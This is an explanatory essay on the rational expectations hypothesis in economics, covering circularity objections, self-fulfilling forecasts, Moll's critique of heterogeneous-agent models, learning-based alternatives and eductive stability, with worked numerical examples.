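For models with several equations, economists use a condition that Blanchard and Kahn published in 1980, which *Policy Maker's Credibility with Predetermined Instruments for Forward-Looking Targets* (2020) quotes. A model has one bounded solution if the number of independent ways it can explode, as the share price does above 60, equals the number of variables that can jump immediately. Prices can jump, for example, while the stock of machines is inherited from the past. If there are fewer ways to explode than variables that can jump, the model has more than one bounded solution.

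Cass and Shell (1983) found in *Do Sunspots Matter?* that sunspots can matter when generations overlap and people can trade only during their own lifetimes, because nobody can buy insurance before being born. In a static economy with complete markets, everyone can insure against every event in advance, so sunspots cannot matter.

Economists have proposed several ways to choose among the solutions. John Taylor suggested in 1977 that people would coordinate on the one in which the price varies least, but this criterion can't be used when the indeterminate variable is not a price. *The Origin and the Resolution of Nonuniqueness in Linear Rational Expectations* (2018) selects the solution with the smallest squared forecast errors, which is unique for a broad class of models. Both proposals add a requirement to rational expectations. In a model with many solutions, a person who knew every equation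 would still need to know which solution everyone else expected in order to know what to expect.

### The case for the hypothesis

Muth's main argument was that if the theory predicted prices much better than firms did, somebody who knew the theory could make money by speculating, running a firm or selling forecasts. Suppose the farmers in Market A plant for a price of 60 after the good harvest, when the price will average 57. A dealer could contract in spring to deliver the crop in autumn at 59, and then buy it for 57. As more dealers did this, the contract price would fall, farmers would notice and plant less, and the autumn price would rise. The opportunity would disappear when both prices reached 58, the rational forecast.

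This argument is most convincing where well-informed people can easily trade against other people's mistakes. Robert Shiller told the 2011 panel that he had first applied the hypothesis to bonds because professionals manage them. When he looked at housing, however, he found no reliable record of American house prices, so he and Karl Case had to construct one. Home buyers could hardly have based statistical forecasts on figures that nobody had collected. Dale Mortensen, also on the panel, doubted that households act as well-informed, sophisticated forecasters in many of their decisions, such as planning for a pension.

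Sargent defends the hypothesis by arguing that people who forecast the same price repeatedly have an incentive to remove avoidable errors, so their errors should not keep falling on one side. He limits this argument to recurrent situations, in which the future tends to unfold from the past in a stable way. Even there, the argument supports something weaker than the full hypothesis. According to QuantEcon, describing rational expectations as the removal of systematic errors is "suggestive, but misleading", because the hypothesis usually assumes that people know probabilities the economist still has to estimate.

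Another defence of the hypothesis is that it limits the beliefs economists can assume. If a model may include any beliefs, it can produce almost any outcome and therefore predicts nothing. Muth also valued having one principle that applies to every market and that economists can relax in a controlled way. For instance, the same methods can show what happens to prices if firms give too much weight to the latest news. These are good reasons to start with rational expectations, but they are not evidence that people forecast this way. Muth later described the 1961 paper as largely a reaction against models that combined very naive expectations with highly rational decisions.

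Lucas and Prescott defended their version against the objection by arguing that if demand shifts in a regular way, rational forecasts are more plausible than any simple adaptive rule, and if it does not, a different theory of expectations "will certainly not improve matters". The first claim is persuasive for firms that have watched the same market for years. The second does not follow, because a rule that gives more weight to recent prices can adjust after an unforeseen change, while a forecast based on the old probabilities will go on being wrong. Mortensen found rational expectations the natural way to model a stable and simple environment, but admitted not knowing how to handle events that nobody had anticipated.

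## Is the hypothesis circular?

Critics call rational expectations circular for at least three reasons. The first is that the definition itself seems circular, because the price depends on the forecast and the forecast has to equal the model's prediction of the price. The second is that nobody can forecast correctly without first knowing everybody else's forecasts. The third is that the hypothesis describes a state in which forecasts are correct but does not explain how people get there. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

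### Two unknowns in two equations

A reader raised the circularity objection with the economist David Glasner in *Making Sense of Rational Expectations*, a post on the Uneasy Money blog. The reader argued that outcomes depend on what people do, which depends on what they expect. Since what they expect is supposed to be the outcome, the reader asked how any outcome could be determinate. Glasner replied that most expectations would not come true if people held them, so requiring expectations to come true is demanding.

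Without noise, the hypothesis adds a second equation, expected price = price, to the price equation of Market A. Both equations contain both unknowns, as the supply and demand equations do in any textbook market. The hypothesis would be empty only if every forecast satisfied both equations, and only a forecast of 60 does.

Rational expectations requires solving for the price and the forecast at the same time, which is not a logical fault. Whether the hypothesis picks out a particular forecast depends on the model. In a market where the price always equals the expected price, every forecast comes true, so the hypothesis rules none out. If the price is always 10 more than people expect, no forecast comes true, so the hypothesis contradicts the model.

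### Holmes and Moriarty

Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, believed that in some situations no forecast could be right. His 1935 article *Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium* attacked economists who built perfect foresight into their theories. He complained that a person with such foresight would have to "master economic theory" (Moll's translation) and know how everybody else's actions affect prices.

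Morgenstern's example came from Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, from which he can escape to the Continent. He has seen his enemy Professor Moriarty on the platform and assumes Moriarty will follow in a special train. Holmes can stay on to Dover or get off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, and Moriarty has the same choice. If they get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

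If Holmes and Moriarty both predict that Holmes will go to Dover, Moriarty will go there too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. If both predict Canterbury, Holmes should stay on the train. Any definite prediction they share gives Holmes a reason to make it false. Morgenstern concluded that only an arbitrary decision, and no amount of thinking, could end this chain of guess and counter-guess.

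Von Neumann and Morgenstern found a way out in their book on game theory, as Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, recounts. They gave each outcome a value to Moriarty, which Holmes tries to keep as low as possible:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Each man should choose at random, using what game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4. Moriarty then gets 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average by going to Dover, and 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 100 = 40 by getting off at Canterbury, so he gains nothing from knowing Holmes's probabilities. Holmes's two choices are also equally good for him if Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6. Each can forecast the other's probabilities correctly, and neither has a reason to change his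 own. Holmes has a 48 per cent chance of dying, a 16 per cent chance of reaching the Continent, and a 36 per cent chance of slipping away at Canterbury.

A probabilistic forecast can therefore be right even when no definite forecast can be, and Muth's hypothesis requires only correct probabilities. The men's behaviour is still partly unexplained, because at these odds both stations are equally good for each of them, so neither man has a positive reason to choose with exactly those probabilities.

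The story is also a poor model of a crop market. Holmes wants Moriarty's forecast to be wrong, but no farmer gains by making another farmer's forecast wrong, and one farmer's planting hardly affects the price. A forecast that everyone reads is a closer parallel.

### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1928 Morgenstern argued that a widely trusted economic forecast would change what people do and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the formal reply, which came in two 1954 papers. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. All three asked whether a forecaster who knows how the public will react can publish a forecast that still comes true.

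Suppose a candidate called Smith would win 59 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to help the underdog, so each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50 costs Smith half a point:

Smith's share = 59 − 0.5 × (forecast − 50)

If the forecaster publishes 59, Smith gets 54.5. If the forecaster publishes 54.5, Smith gets 56.75. But if the forecaster publishes 56, Smith loses 3 points and gets exactly 56.

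Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that such a forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Write R(x) for Smith's share, in per cent, after a forecast of x. The proof for a single variable takes three steps:

1. A vote share cannot be negative. If the forecast is 0, the result is therefore at least as high as the forecast, so R(0) − 0 is zero or more.
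2. A vote share cannot exceed 100. If the forecast is 100, the result is at most as high as the forecast, so R(100) − 100 is zero or less.
3. If R is continuous, so is R(x) − x. A continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere in between. At that point R(x) = x, and the forecast comes true.

For several variables, such as the prices of many goods, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

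There may be more than one such forecast. Suppose instead that voters like to join the winning side. Smith gets 40 per cent after any forecast below 45, 60 per cent after any forecast above 55, and a share that rises steadily from 40 to 60 in between. Forecasts of 40, 50 and 60 would each come true, so the forecaster could decide the election without publishing anything false. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) finds that when people do whatever they expect others to do, a trusted public forecast can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible.

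The proof does not provide a way to find the right forecast. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the theorem described a series of forecasts that closes in on the right value as each is corrected for the public's reaction to the one before. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. Suppose the underdog effect is stronger, so that Smith, who would get 65 per cent without a forecast, loses one and a half points for each point the forecast is above 50 and gains as much for each point below. A forecast of 56 again comes true. But a forecaster who starts with 65 and publishes each result as the next forecast will go from 65 to 42.5 to 76.25, further from 56 each time, as happens with naive farmers in Market B.

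Convergence requires the reaction to be weak enough as well as continuous. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give such a condition for machine-learning models that are retrained on data their own predictions have changed. For a forecast of a single average, it reduces to the cobweb condition that α lies between −1 and 1.

To publish 56 straight away, the forecaster would have to know exactly how voters would react, including how many would believe the forecast. If only half of them do, the underdog effect is half as strong and the forecast that comes true is 57.2. Palacio-Vera concludes that forecasters may never discover the correct forecast even when it exists.

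Muth built on the 1954 proofs, but according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), both Modigliani and Simon disliked rational expectations. This is consistent with their proofs, which showed that some forecast would come true if people believed it, whereas Muth's hypothesis is that people already hold that forecast before anyone publishes it.

### Voters who react in jumps

The proof depends on continuity, and people's choices are not continuous. In a 1998 letter to Times Higher Education, the cosmologist John Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Barrow was answering the economist Steven Durlauf, who thought this criticism of Simon missed the point.

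The objection is sound, as the example of a ten-member committee shows. Five members always vote for Smith, four always vote against, and the tenth votes for Smith only if the forecast gives Smith fewer than 5.5 votes. Any forecast below 5.5 therefore leads to 6 votes and any other forecast leads to 5, so no forecast, whole or fractional, can be correct.

The problem may be negligible in a large electorate, because one vote in a million changes the result by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. If voters change their minds at many different values of the forecast, the result moves in tiny steps, and some forecast will come true to within the size of one step. The problem remains if many people react at the same value, for instance if a tenth of the electorate stays at home once a forecast shows Smith above 50 per cent. The sociologist Richard Henshel argued in 1995 that continuous reactions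 are so unrealistic that the theorem rarely applies.

Forecasters also don't need continuity if they choose at random, as Holmes did. Suppose the committee's forecaster publishes 5.49 or 5.5 with equal probability. Smith then gets 6 votes half the time and 5 votes the other half, so the average result is 5.5 and the average forecast is 5.495. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can learn randomised forecasts of this general kind from data, even when the public's reaction is unknown and discontinuous, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed limits. But Perdomo shows that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the committee, a reader who cannot tell 5.49 from 5.5 learns nothing about whether Smith will get 5 votes or 6.

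Models of whole economies do not always have a correct forecast either. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### What will the others forecast?

Farmers in a crop market have no published forecast to coordinate them. Like the well-informed farmer in Market A, each needs to know what the others expect. Roman Frydman and Edmund Phelps argued in the introduction to *Individual Forecasting and Aggregate Outcomes* (1983) that a sensible person with the right model has no reason to forecast with it unless they have some assurance that others do the same.

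The problem is harder if people have different information. Frydman argued in *Towards an Understanding of Market Processes* (1982) that firms in a decentralised market have to forecast the average opinion of other firms, which they cannot observe.

To see what this involves, suppose that demand in Market A varies from year to year:

price = m − 0.5 × average forecast

Here m is 90 in a normal year, but farmers cannot see it before they plant. Each farmer has a private clue, perhaps from talking to local buyers, and each clue contains a different error. If the errors vary as much as m itself does, a farmer should believe half of what the clue suggests. One whose clue puts m at 100 should therefore expect 95. If m is 95, the other farmers' clues will also average 95. What price this farmer should expect depends on what the others do with their clues:

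- If they ignore them and expect 60 as usual, the farmer should expect 95 − 30 = 65.
- If they raise their price forecasts by the full amount of the clue, the average forecast will be 65. The farmer should expect 95 − 32.5 = 62.5.
- If they raise their forecasts by 40 per cent of the clue, the average will be 62 and the farmer should expect 95 − 31 = 64. That is also 40 per cent of the farmer's own clue, which was 10 above normal.

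In the rational-expectations equilibrium, everybody uses 40 per cent. An economist finds this fraction by solving w = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5w), where w is the fraction everybody uses. The first 0.5 is the part of the clue that a farmer believes, and the bracket is how much the price rises per unit of m when the others use w. The farmer could also start with a forecast of 65 and allow for what the others expect, then for what they expect others to expect, and so on. The forecast would move to 63.75, then to 64.06, and settle at 64.

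An endless chain of guesses about guesses can therefore have a definite answer. But to calculate it, the farmer has to know how accurate the other farmers' clues are and be confident that they will all use the same 40 per cent. The farmer can't learn either of these things from their own clue.

Robert Townsend's *Forecasting the Forecasts of Others* (1983) studies a version of this problem over time. In its model, firms see different information about demand and learn from prices, which depend on what other firms have inferred. Each firm then has to keep track of the average forecast, the average forecast of that average, and so on without end. Townsend analysed rational-expectations equilibria of such economies, so the regress does not rule them out, but it greatly increases what each firm has to calculate.

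### From existence to attainment

None of these proofs explains why people would hold the equilibrium forecast. Friedrich Hayek had separated the two questions in 1937, after Morgenstern's attack. He defined equilibrium as a state in which nobody's plans rest on mistaken expectations, so correct foresight is part of the definition rather than something people must have before an economy can reach equilibrium. In his view, people need to be right only about what matters for their own plans, not about everything in the future.

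Defined this way, equilibrium is a resting point, and an economist can identify it without claiming that the economy will reach it. Glasner notes that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, who proved in 1954 that a general equilibrium exists, made no such claim. A separate theory has to explain how an economy reaches equilibrium. In *Economics and Knowledge*, Hayek regarded that theory as the empirical part of economics because it consists of statements about how people acquire knowledge.

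This reply answers the charge that the hypothesis is incomplete, but it doesn't support Muth's claim that rational expectations describe what firms do. If the theory only identifies forecasts that would come true once people held them, economists need some other reason to believe that people hold them.

People may not be able to learn the equilibrium belief from experience, because the evidence may not single it out. Dávila's *The Rationality of Expectations Formation* (2016) starts from the fact that different beliefs can justify the same action. For example, a farmer who cares only about the average price will plant the same amount whether she expects exactly 60 or thinks 40 and 80 equally likely. In the paper's model, overlapping generations have limited memories, so each has seen only part of the price history. Everyone holds a belief that fits the prices they have seen at least as well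 as any other belief that would justify their choices. Even so, the economy can fluctuate in ways that no rational-expectations equilibrium allows. This difference disappears when memories are unlimited, so the problem arises only for people who learn from short records.

The economist Alan Kirman (2014), in *Is it rational to have rational expectations?*, criticizes the hypothesis more broadly. Kirman says economists replaced the original idea, that people do not make systematic mistakes, with the much stronger assumption that people fully understand how the economy evolves. Such people would have to forecast their own future development as well as that of their surroundings, which Kirman finds unjustified. Frydman and Goldberg (2015), in *Change and Rationality in Macroeconomics and Finance Theory*, support a similar criticism with the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that if human knowledge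 grows, nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow.

These arguments matter little in a market like Muth's, where farmers forecast one season ahead and the rules stay the same. They matter more for an investor whose return depends on what people will believe in ten years. The investor can assign probabilities to discoveries somebody has already imagined, but not to ideas nobody has had.

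Kirman also argues that people may coordinate on self-fulfilling expectations without being rational. If everyone in the election with three possible results trusts an astrologer who predicts 60 per cent for Smith, the prediction will come true. By Muth's definition, a forecast that matches the model's prediction is rational whatever led people to it, even superstition. Kirman's point is that a correct forecast of this kind does not show that people understand the economy.

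## How much would agents have to know and compute?

A shared superstition can produce a correct forecast by luck, but people who work the forecast out for themselves need a lot of information. Vedolin (2023) lists the economy's equations and the distribution of the shocks that hit it. When prices depend on the decisions of many different people, the list gets longer. A rational forecaster then has to know:

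- the equations of the economy and the numbers in them
- which shocks can occur, how likely they are and how long their effects last
- the current circumstances of everyone whose decisions affect the price
- the rules by which all these people decide, including how they forecast

Farmers in Market A need to know only a few numbers, namely the slopes of supply and demand, the size of last season's harvest shock and the share of it that carries over (60 per cent). They also need to be confident that the other farmers are using the same numbers.

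Agents would still have to learn even these few numbers. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that a person trying to learn the probabilities of future events faces the same problems as an economist. Both have limited data, which support a conclusion only when combined with assumptions. Economists seldom learn such probabilities completely and often can't learn much about them at all. Manski therefore called it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that people's expectations are generally even approximately rational.

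Adam and Marcet (2011), in *Internal rationality, imperfect market knowledge and asset prices*, distinguish between making good decisions given one's beliefs and having correct beliefs about the market. In most models, correct beliefs include knowing exactly what price would follow any possible event. Markets could supply this knowledge if, for example, people could buy grain now to be delivered next autumn only if there is a drought, but such markets often don't exist. Marcet and Adam, in *Internal Rationality and Asset Prices*, show that investors can't work out the price of a share just from knowing how dividends behave and how to decide optimally, because a buyer who plans to resell the share also has to know what later buyers will expect.

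### Why would a borrower forecast everyone else's wealth?

Moll argues that these demands become extremely implausible in models with both rich and poor households. His example is a person who wants to forecast interest rates before taking out a mortgage. In such a model, the interest rate depends on how much capital households have saved, and how much they will save depends on who owns what today.

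An invented economy with two households shows why. Suppose the interest rate, in per cent, is 14 minus a twentieth of the households' total wealth. Each household's wealth next year will be 20, plus 80 per cent of the first 100 it owns today, plus everything it owns above 100.

| | Wealth today | Interest rate today | Wealth next year | Interest rate next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal economy | 100 and 100 | 4% | 100 and 100 | 4% |
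| Unequal economy | 0 and 200 | 4% | 20 and 200 | 3% |

Someone who sees only today's interest rate cannot tell whether it will stay at 4 per cent or fall to 3. To forecast it, they have to know how wealth is divided, not just the total, which is 200 in both economies.

A variable has the Markov property if its past values add nothing to a forecast based on its present value. In this economy, the interest rate lacks the Markov property, although the full list of who owns what has it.

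The division of wealth matters here only because the rich household keeps a larger share of its wealth than the poor one. If both followed the rule "20 plus 80 per cent of everything", the unequal households would own 20 and 180 next year. Total wealth would again be 200, and the interest rate would be 4 per cent in both economies.

### A decision problem with 100,000 dimensions

Moll shows where the distribution of wealth enters the decisions of a household that plans for two years. His version includes a choice of working hours, which is left out here. The household has wealth a and earning ability y. G is the distribution of wealth and earning ability across all households, z is the productivity of the economy, and a dash marks next year's values. The household chooses how much to consume (c) and how much to save (a′):

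**V₀(a, y, G, z) = max { u(c) + β × E[V₁(a′, y′, G′, z′)] }**

subject to c + a′ = w(G, z) × y + (1 + r(G, z)) × a

V₀ is a value function. It gives the most satisfaction the household can expect over both years from its starting position. u(c) is the satisfaction from this year's consumption, and β, a number slightly below one, is the weight on next year. The second line says that consumption and savings must add up to the household's wages plus its wealth with interest, where w is the wage and r the interest rate. In the second year the household spends everything it has:

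V₁(a′, y′, G′, z′) = u( w(G′, z′) × y′ + (1 + r(G′, z′)) × a′ )

The wealth distribution G affects the household only through the wage and the interest rate. But next year's wage and interest rate depend on next year's distribution, G′, so the household has to form an expectation over all the distributions that might arise. To do that, it needs to know today's distribution and the saving rule of every other household. With a longer horizon, it has to solve the same problem for every year. Mathematicians call the resulting equation the Master equation, and its nickname is the "Monster equation".

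To show how large G is, Moll supposes that the computer sorts households into 100,000 groups by wealth and earning ability. G is then a list of 100,000 shares, although a household cares about only two prices. A table that recorded only whether each share was high or low would need 2^100,000 rows, a number with about 30,000 digits. The matrix that describes how households move between groups has ten billion entries.

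A computer can easily calculate next year's distribution from this year's if it has the saving rules. The problem becomes intractable only when the households in the model must make this calculation for every possible future before they decide how much to save. Moll asks how economists can assume that ordinary households solve a problem that the best available algorithms cannot.

This is a convincing argument against taking the hypothesis literally, but it does not show that households with less information would behave very differently. They only need to make good decisions in the situations they actually face, and a simple rule may come close to the rational one.

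### Shortcuts for the economist

Most recent work on such models avoids the Master equation. One method assumes an "MIT shock", a single surprise that nobody thought possible, after which everyone knows the whole future path of prices. Another replaces the model's curves with straight lines near the economy's normal state, so that only the average forecast of each price matters. With either method, households no longer have to consider many possible distributions.

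These methods work for small disturbances but not for financial crises, in which an economy may move far from its normal state and stay there for years. Moll illustrates the problem with the function ln(1 + x), which economists might approximate from its behaviour near x = 0. At x = 2 the true value is about 1.1, but an approximation with three terms gives 2.7 and one with five terms gives 5.1, so adding terms makes the answer worse. Moll also cites a test by Leland Farmer and Alexis Akira Toda on a model of share prices, in which the simplest approximation overstated the return on shares by four percentage points.

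The shortcuts also make the calculation easier without making the households more realistic. After an MIT shock, they still know every future price exactly.

Per Krusell and Anthony Smith took a different approach in 1998, as did Wouter Den Haan in 1996. In their models, households forecast prices from a few summary figures, such as average wealth, instead of the whole distribution. The calculation goes in a loop:

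1. Guess a rule that predicts next year's average wealth from this year's.
2. Work out the best decisions for households that believe this rule.
3. Simulate an economy of such households, keeping track of the full distribution.
4. Fit a new rule to the simulated averages. If it differs from the guess, start again with the new rule.

When the loop ends, the perceived law of motion fits the averages that result when households act on it. This is again a fixed point, but households have to track one or two numbers instead of 100,000.

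The shortcut would fail in the two-household economy. Average wealth is 100 in both cases, so any rule based on average wealth must predict the same interest rate for both. The shortcut works well if most of the wealth belongs to households whose saving rules are close to the same straight line, because shifting wealth between them hardly changes total saving.

Moll accepts that the shortcut greatly simplifies the calculation, but finds it unrealistic for the same reason as the full version. He knows of no evidence that anyone forecasts interest rates by forecasting average American wealth. He prefers a variant in which the summary figures are the prices themselves, so households forecast future interest rates from observed ones.

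### What should a replacement achieve?

If households forecast prices directly, an economist has to decide which of countless forecasting rules they use. Moll admits "I only know the problem, not the solution!" but proposes three criteria for choosing one.

A replacement for rational expectations should make the household's own problem easier to solve. This excludes models that start from the rational forecast and then distort it, because somebody has to calculate that forecast first.

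**Evidence.** It should fit what economists know about real forecasts, including how widely people disagree.

Beliefs should respond to how prices actually behave. Forecasts should be roughly right in familiar, stable conditions. They may be less accurate in new conditions, but they should still change when policy changes. An economist who took forecasts from a survey and assumed they would stay the same under a new policy would be open to the Lucas critique.

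If beliefs must respond to prices, an economist cannot simplify by taking beliefs as given, as in a temporary equilibrium. The economist has to look for beliefs and prices that fit each other, although the fit no longer has to be exact. Moll suggests judging forecast errors by how much worse off they make people, so large but harmless errors would be acceptable.

### Learning from simulated prices

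*Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Moll, puts part of this programme into practice. In reinforcement learning, a computer program improves its decisions through simulated experience, without being given a description of the process that generates the experience. Programs have learned to play Go this way.

The households in this model know their own budgets and the probabilities of changes in their own earnings. They don't know the distribution of wealth, other households' decision rules or the process that generates prices. Their decisions can depend only on their own situation, current prices and, in some versions, the current state of productivity. The program starts with a guess at the decision rule and simulates several hundred histories of the economy in which everybody follows it, finding the prices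 that clear the markets each year. It then calculates the average lifetime satisfaction under the rule and adjusts the rule slightly to raise that average, treating the prices as given. It repeats these steps until the rule stops changing.

In the Krusell–Smith model, this takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor. Yang and colleagues compared the result with a rational-expectations solution from an earlier method, which uses neural networks to account for the whole distribution. They gave both economies the same initial distribution and sequence of productivity shocks, and the paths of total consumption and total capital were nearly indistinguishable.

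So at least in this model, households can produce almost the rational-expectations outcome without most of the knowledge on the list. But the model makes this easier than it looks. Firms pay 64 per cent of output to labour and 36 per cent to the owners of capital, capital loses 8 per cent of its value each year, and the labour supply is fixed at one unit. Total capital therefore equals

0.5625 × wage / (interest rate + 0.08)

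A household that sees both prices can work out total wealth, the kind of average that Krusell and Smith's households use. The close match suggests that finer details of the distribution matter little in this economy, but it doesn't show that current prices are enough in other economies.

Yang and colleagues also tested a model in which households lend to one another and the interest rate is the only price. Letting households remember last year's interest rate as well as this year's made almost no difference to their decisions. A much longer memory could help in principle, because under certain mathematical conditions an infinite record of past prices contains everything a rational forecaster needs, even if nobody sees the distribution. But Yang and colleagues did not compare the lending model with a full rational-expectations solution, so the test cannot show how much households lose by using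 only one or two years of interest rates.

The households also replace knowledge with an enormous amount of experience. In the lending model, 512 histories of 170 years each come to about 87,000 years of prices, and the program runs hundreds of rounds of simulation. In the Krusell–Smith model, with only 24 histories, the rules for very rich households varied widely between runs because simulated households seldom become that rich. A real person sees only part of one history. The simulator that supplies the experience also contains the full distribution and everyone's decision rules, so somebody still has to know them.

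Yang and colleagues say that the method is not a realistic model of how people learn. It meets Moll's criteria of simplicity and responsiveness, but not his criterion about evidence. They have not yet applied it to financial crises, which were one of Moll's main reasons for wanting a replacement.

### Can any program find the equilibrium?

More data and faster computers would ease all the difficulties so far, but there may also be a logical limit. *Learning Rational Expectations under Computability Constraints* (Spear, 1989) studies economies in which all price functions and forecasts must be computable, meaning a finite program can calculate them. In a broad class of economies, people can learn the rational-expectations equilibria from examples if they have perfect information about the state of nature, meaning the outside events that affect prices.

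Agents without perfect information cannot find the equilibrium. Spear derived this from a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Impossibility results of this kind usually rule out only a method that finds the exact answer in every case. Other methods may still succeed in a simple market such as Market A, or come close to the equilibrium.

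### Behaving as if they knew

Many economists would reply that people need not know any of this as long as they behave as if they did. Finestone (2022), in *Darwinian rational expectations*, explains that economists kept the assumption of rationality, even though experiments had repeatedly contradicted it, because in many cases the economy as a whole works as if people were rational. QuantEcon offers the related defence that consistent beliefs are the end result of a process in which people choose the best way to see their environment.

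Defenders of rational expectations who say that people forecast as if they had solved the equations still have to explain how people come to do so. A child can run to the right place to catch a ball without solving any equations, but only after practising many times and seeing every miss at once. Farmers who sell a crop each year get some practice of this kind. People take out a mortgage only a few times in their lives, and may not find out for years whether their forecast was good.

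Finestone argues that bankruptcy eventually leaves only firms with rational expectations, even if none of them understands the economy or knows any statistics. Firms forecast in different ways and tend to stick to their methods, and those that forecast badly are more likely to fail. Armen Alchian had explained profit-seeking behaviour in a similar way in 1950.

Finestone offers this as an analogy with natural selection, not as a formal model, and the feedback from forecasts to prices complicates it. Bankruptcy can only filter the forecasts that firms already make. If every farmer in Market A expects a price between 40 and 50, those who expect 50 do best, but once they are the only ones left, the price is 65. In the asset-like laboratory market, selection could even remove people who expect the equilibrium price of 60. If almost everyone else expects 70, the price is 69.5, so the majority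 is wrong by only 0.5 while anyone who expects 60 is wrong by 9.5.

Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that when nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off, only people's patience and beliefs determine who survives in the long run. Economies with complete markets, in which people can insure against every event, satisfy this condition. All else equal, the survivors are people who did not rule out the truth at the start and who keep updating their beliefs according to the laws of probability.

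For example, Ann and Bob bet repeatedly on a fair coin. Ann believes the probability of heads is 0.5, and Bob believes it is 0.7. On every toss, each stakes all their money, divided between heads and tails according to these beliefs, and the winning stakes share the pot in proportion to their size. Bob's wealth relative to Ann's is multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 after heads and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 after tails. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.84, so after fifty of each, Bob's relative wealth is less than a five-thousandth of what it was. But if Ann spends a fifth of her money after every toss and Bob spends nothing, each pair of one head and one tail increases Bob's relative wealth by 31 per cent, and Ann's share of their combined wealth shrinks towards zero even though her beliefs are correct.

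In a later paper, Blume and Easley show that the survival conditions in this literature are necessary but not sufficient, so a trader who meets them may still disappear.

A more serious problem for the defence is that the 2006 result may not hold when people cannot insure against everything. Survival can then depend on people's preferences as well, and the market need not select for accurate beliefs. Moll's households are in this situation because they cannot insure against losing income. Economists therefore cannot rely on this theorem to justify assuming that agents have the knowledge they need in the models where they must know the most.

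Selection can also make the market's average forecast worse. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that when only the most accurate trader survives, opposite errors no longer cancel. Suppose half the farmers in Market A expect 50 and the other half expect 68. The average forecast is 59 and the price is 60.5, close to the equilibrium. The farmers who expect 68 are more accurate, but if only they remain, the price falls to 56.

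Finally, accurate forecasts take time and money to produce. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, objected that competition drives out "irrational" producers only if the benefits of rational forecasts outweigh the cost of arriving at them. Muth had assumed that good forecasters would survive, but the only method he gave for forecasting well was to calculate the forecast from complete knowledge of the market.

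The benefits of accurate forecasts may be small in a crop market. Suppose the farmers in Market A ignore last season's good harvest and plant for a price of 60 when the price will average 57. If they plant until the cost of another tonne equals the price they expect, they grow 60 tonnes instead of the 57 that would be most profitable. The last three tonnes cost an average of 58.5 each and sell for 57, a total loss of 4.5 on a crop worth more than 3,700. That is about a tenth of one per cent of the crop's value, which is unlikely to bankrupt any farmer. A farmer who paid more than that for a perfect forecast would be worse off than neighbours who did without one.

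## Can agents reason their way to the equilibrium?

Bankruptcy could in principle remove bad forecasters even if nobody understood the market. Farmers who understand the market perfectly might not need the threat of bankruptcy, because they could work out the equilibrium forecast before planting. Suppose all the farmers know the price equation and want to make as much money as possible. They also know this about one another, know that the others know it, and so on without end. Game theorists call such facts common knowledge.

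Guesnerie (1992), in *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, asked whether such farmers must all expect the equilibrium price. He considered it only half right to argue, as many do, that they must because correct forecasts are in their own interest. He pointed out that a correct forecast has to allow for the forecasts of others, which may be wrong.

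### Ruling out prices round by round

Suppose it is common knowledge that the price will be between 40 and 80. The average forecast must then lie in the same range. In Market A, where price = 90 − 0.5 × expected price, an average forecast of 40 leads to a price of 70 and one of 80 leads to a price of 50. Every farmer can therefore rule out prices below 50 and above 70. Since all of them can work this out, the average forecast must lie between 50 and 70, which narrows the possible prices to between 55 and 65. The next round narrows them to between 57.5 and 62.5, and if the farmers repeat this reasoning forever, the only price left is 60.

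The same reasoning does not narrow the range of forecasts in Market B, where price = 150 − 1.5 × expected price. Forecasts between 40 and 80 lead to prices between 30 and 90, a wider range than the farmers started with, so they cannot rule out any of those forecasts.

A farmer in Market B can even consistently defend expecting a price of 75. The price will be 75 if the others expect 50. They might expect 50 if they think everyone else expects about 66.7, and those people might expect 66.7 if they think the rest expect about 55.6. Each forecast is closer to 60 than the one before, so the chain never leaves the permitted range. In Market A, the price can be 75 only if the others expect 30, which everyone has already ruled out.

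Each round multiplies the width of the range by the absolute value of α, so farmers can reason their way to the equilibrium only if **α lies between −1 and 1**. Economists call such an equilibrium eductively stable. The arithmetic is the same as for naive farmers, but Guesnerie stresses that the rounds take place in "notional time", in the farmers' minds, rather than over successive harvests. Farmers who learn from actual harvests can reach the equilibrium under a weaker condition, as those who make cautious adaptive forecasts do in Market B.

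This result settles part of the circularity objection. Farmers in Market A can deduce what the others will forecast, so they do not need to know it beforehand. Farmers in Market B have no reason to prefer 60 to 75, even if they know the whole model and are certain that the others are rational.

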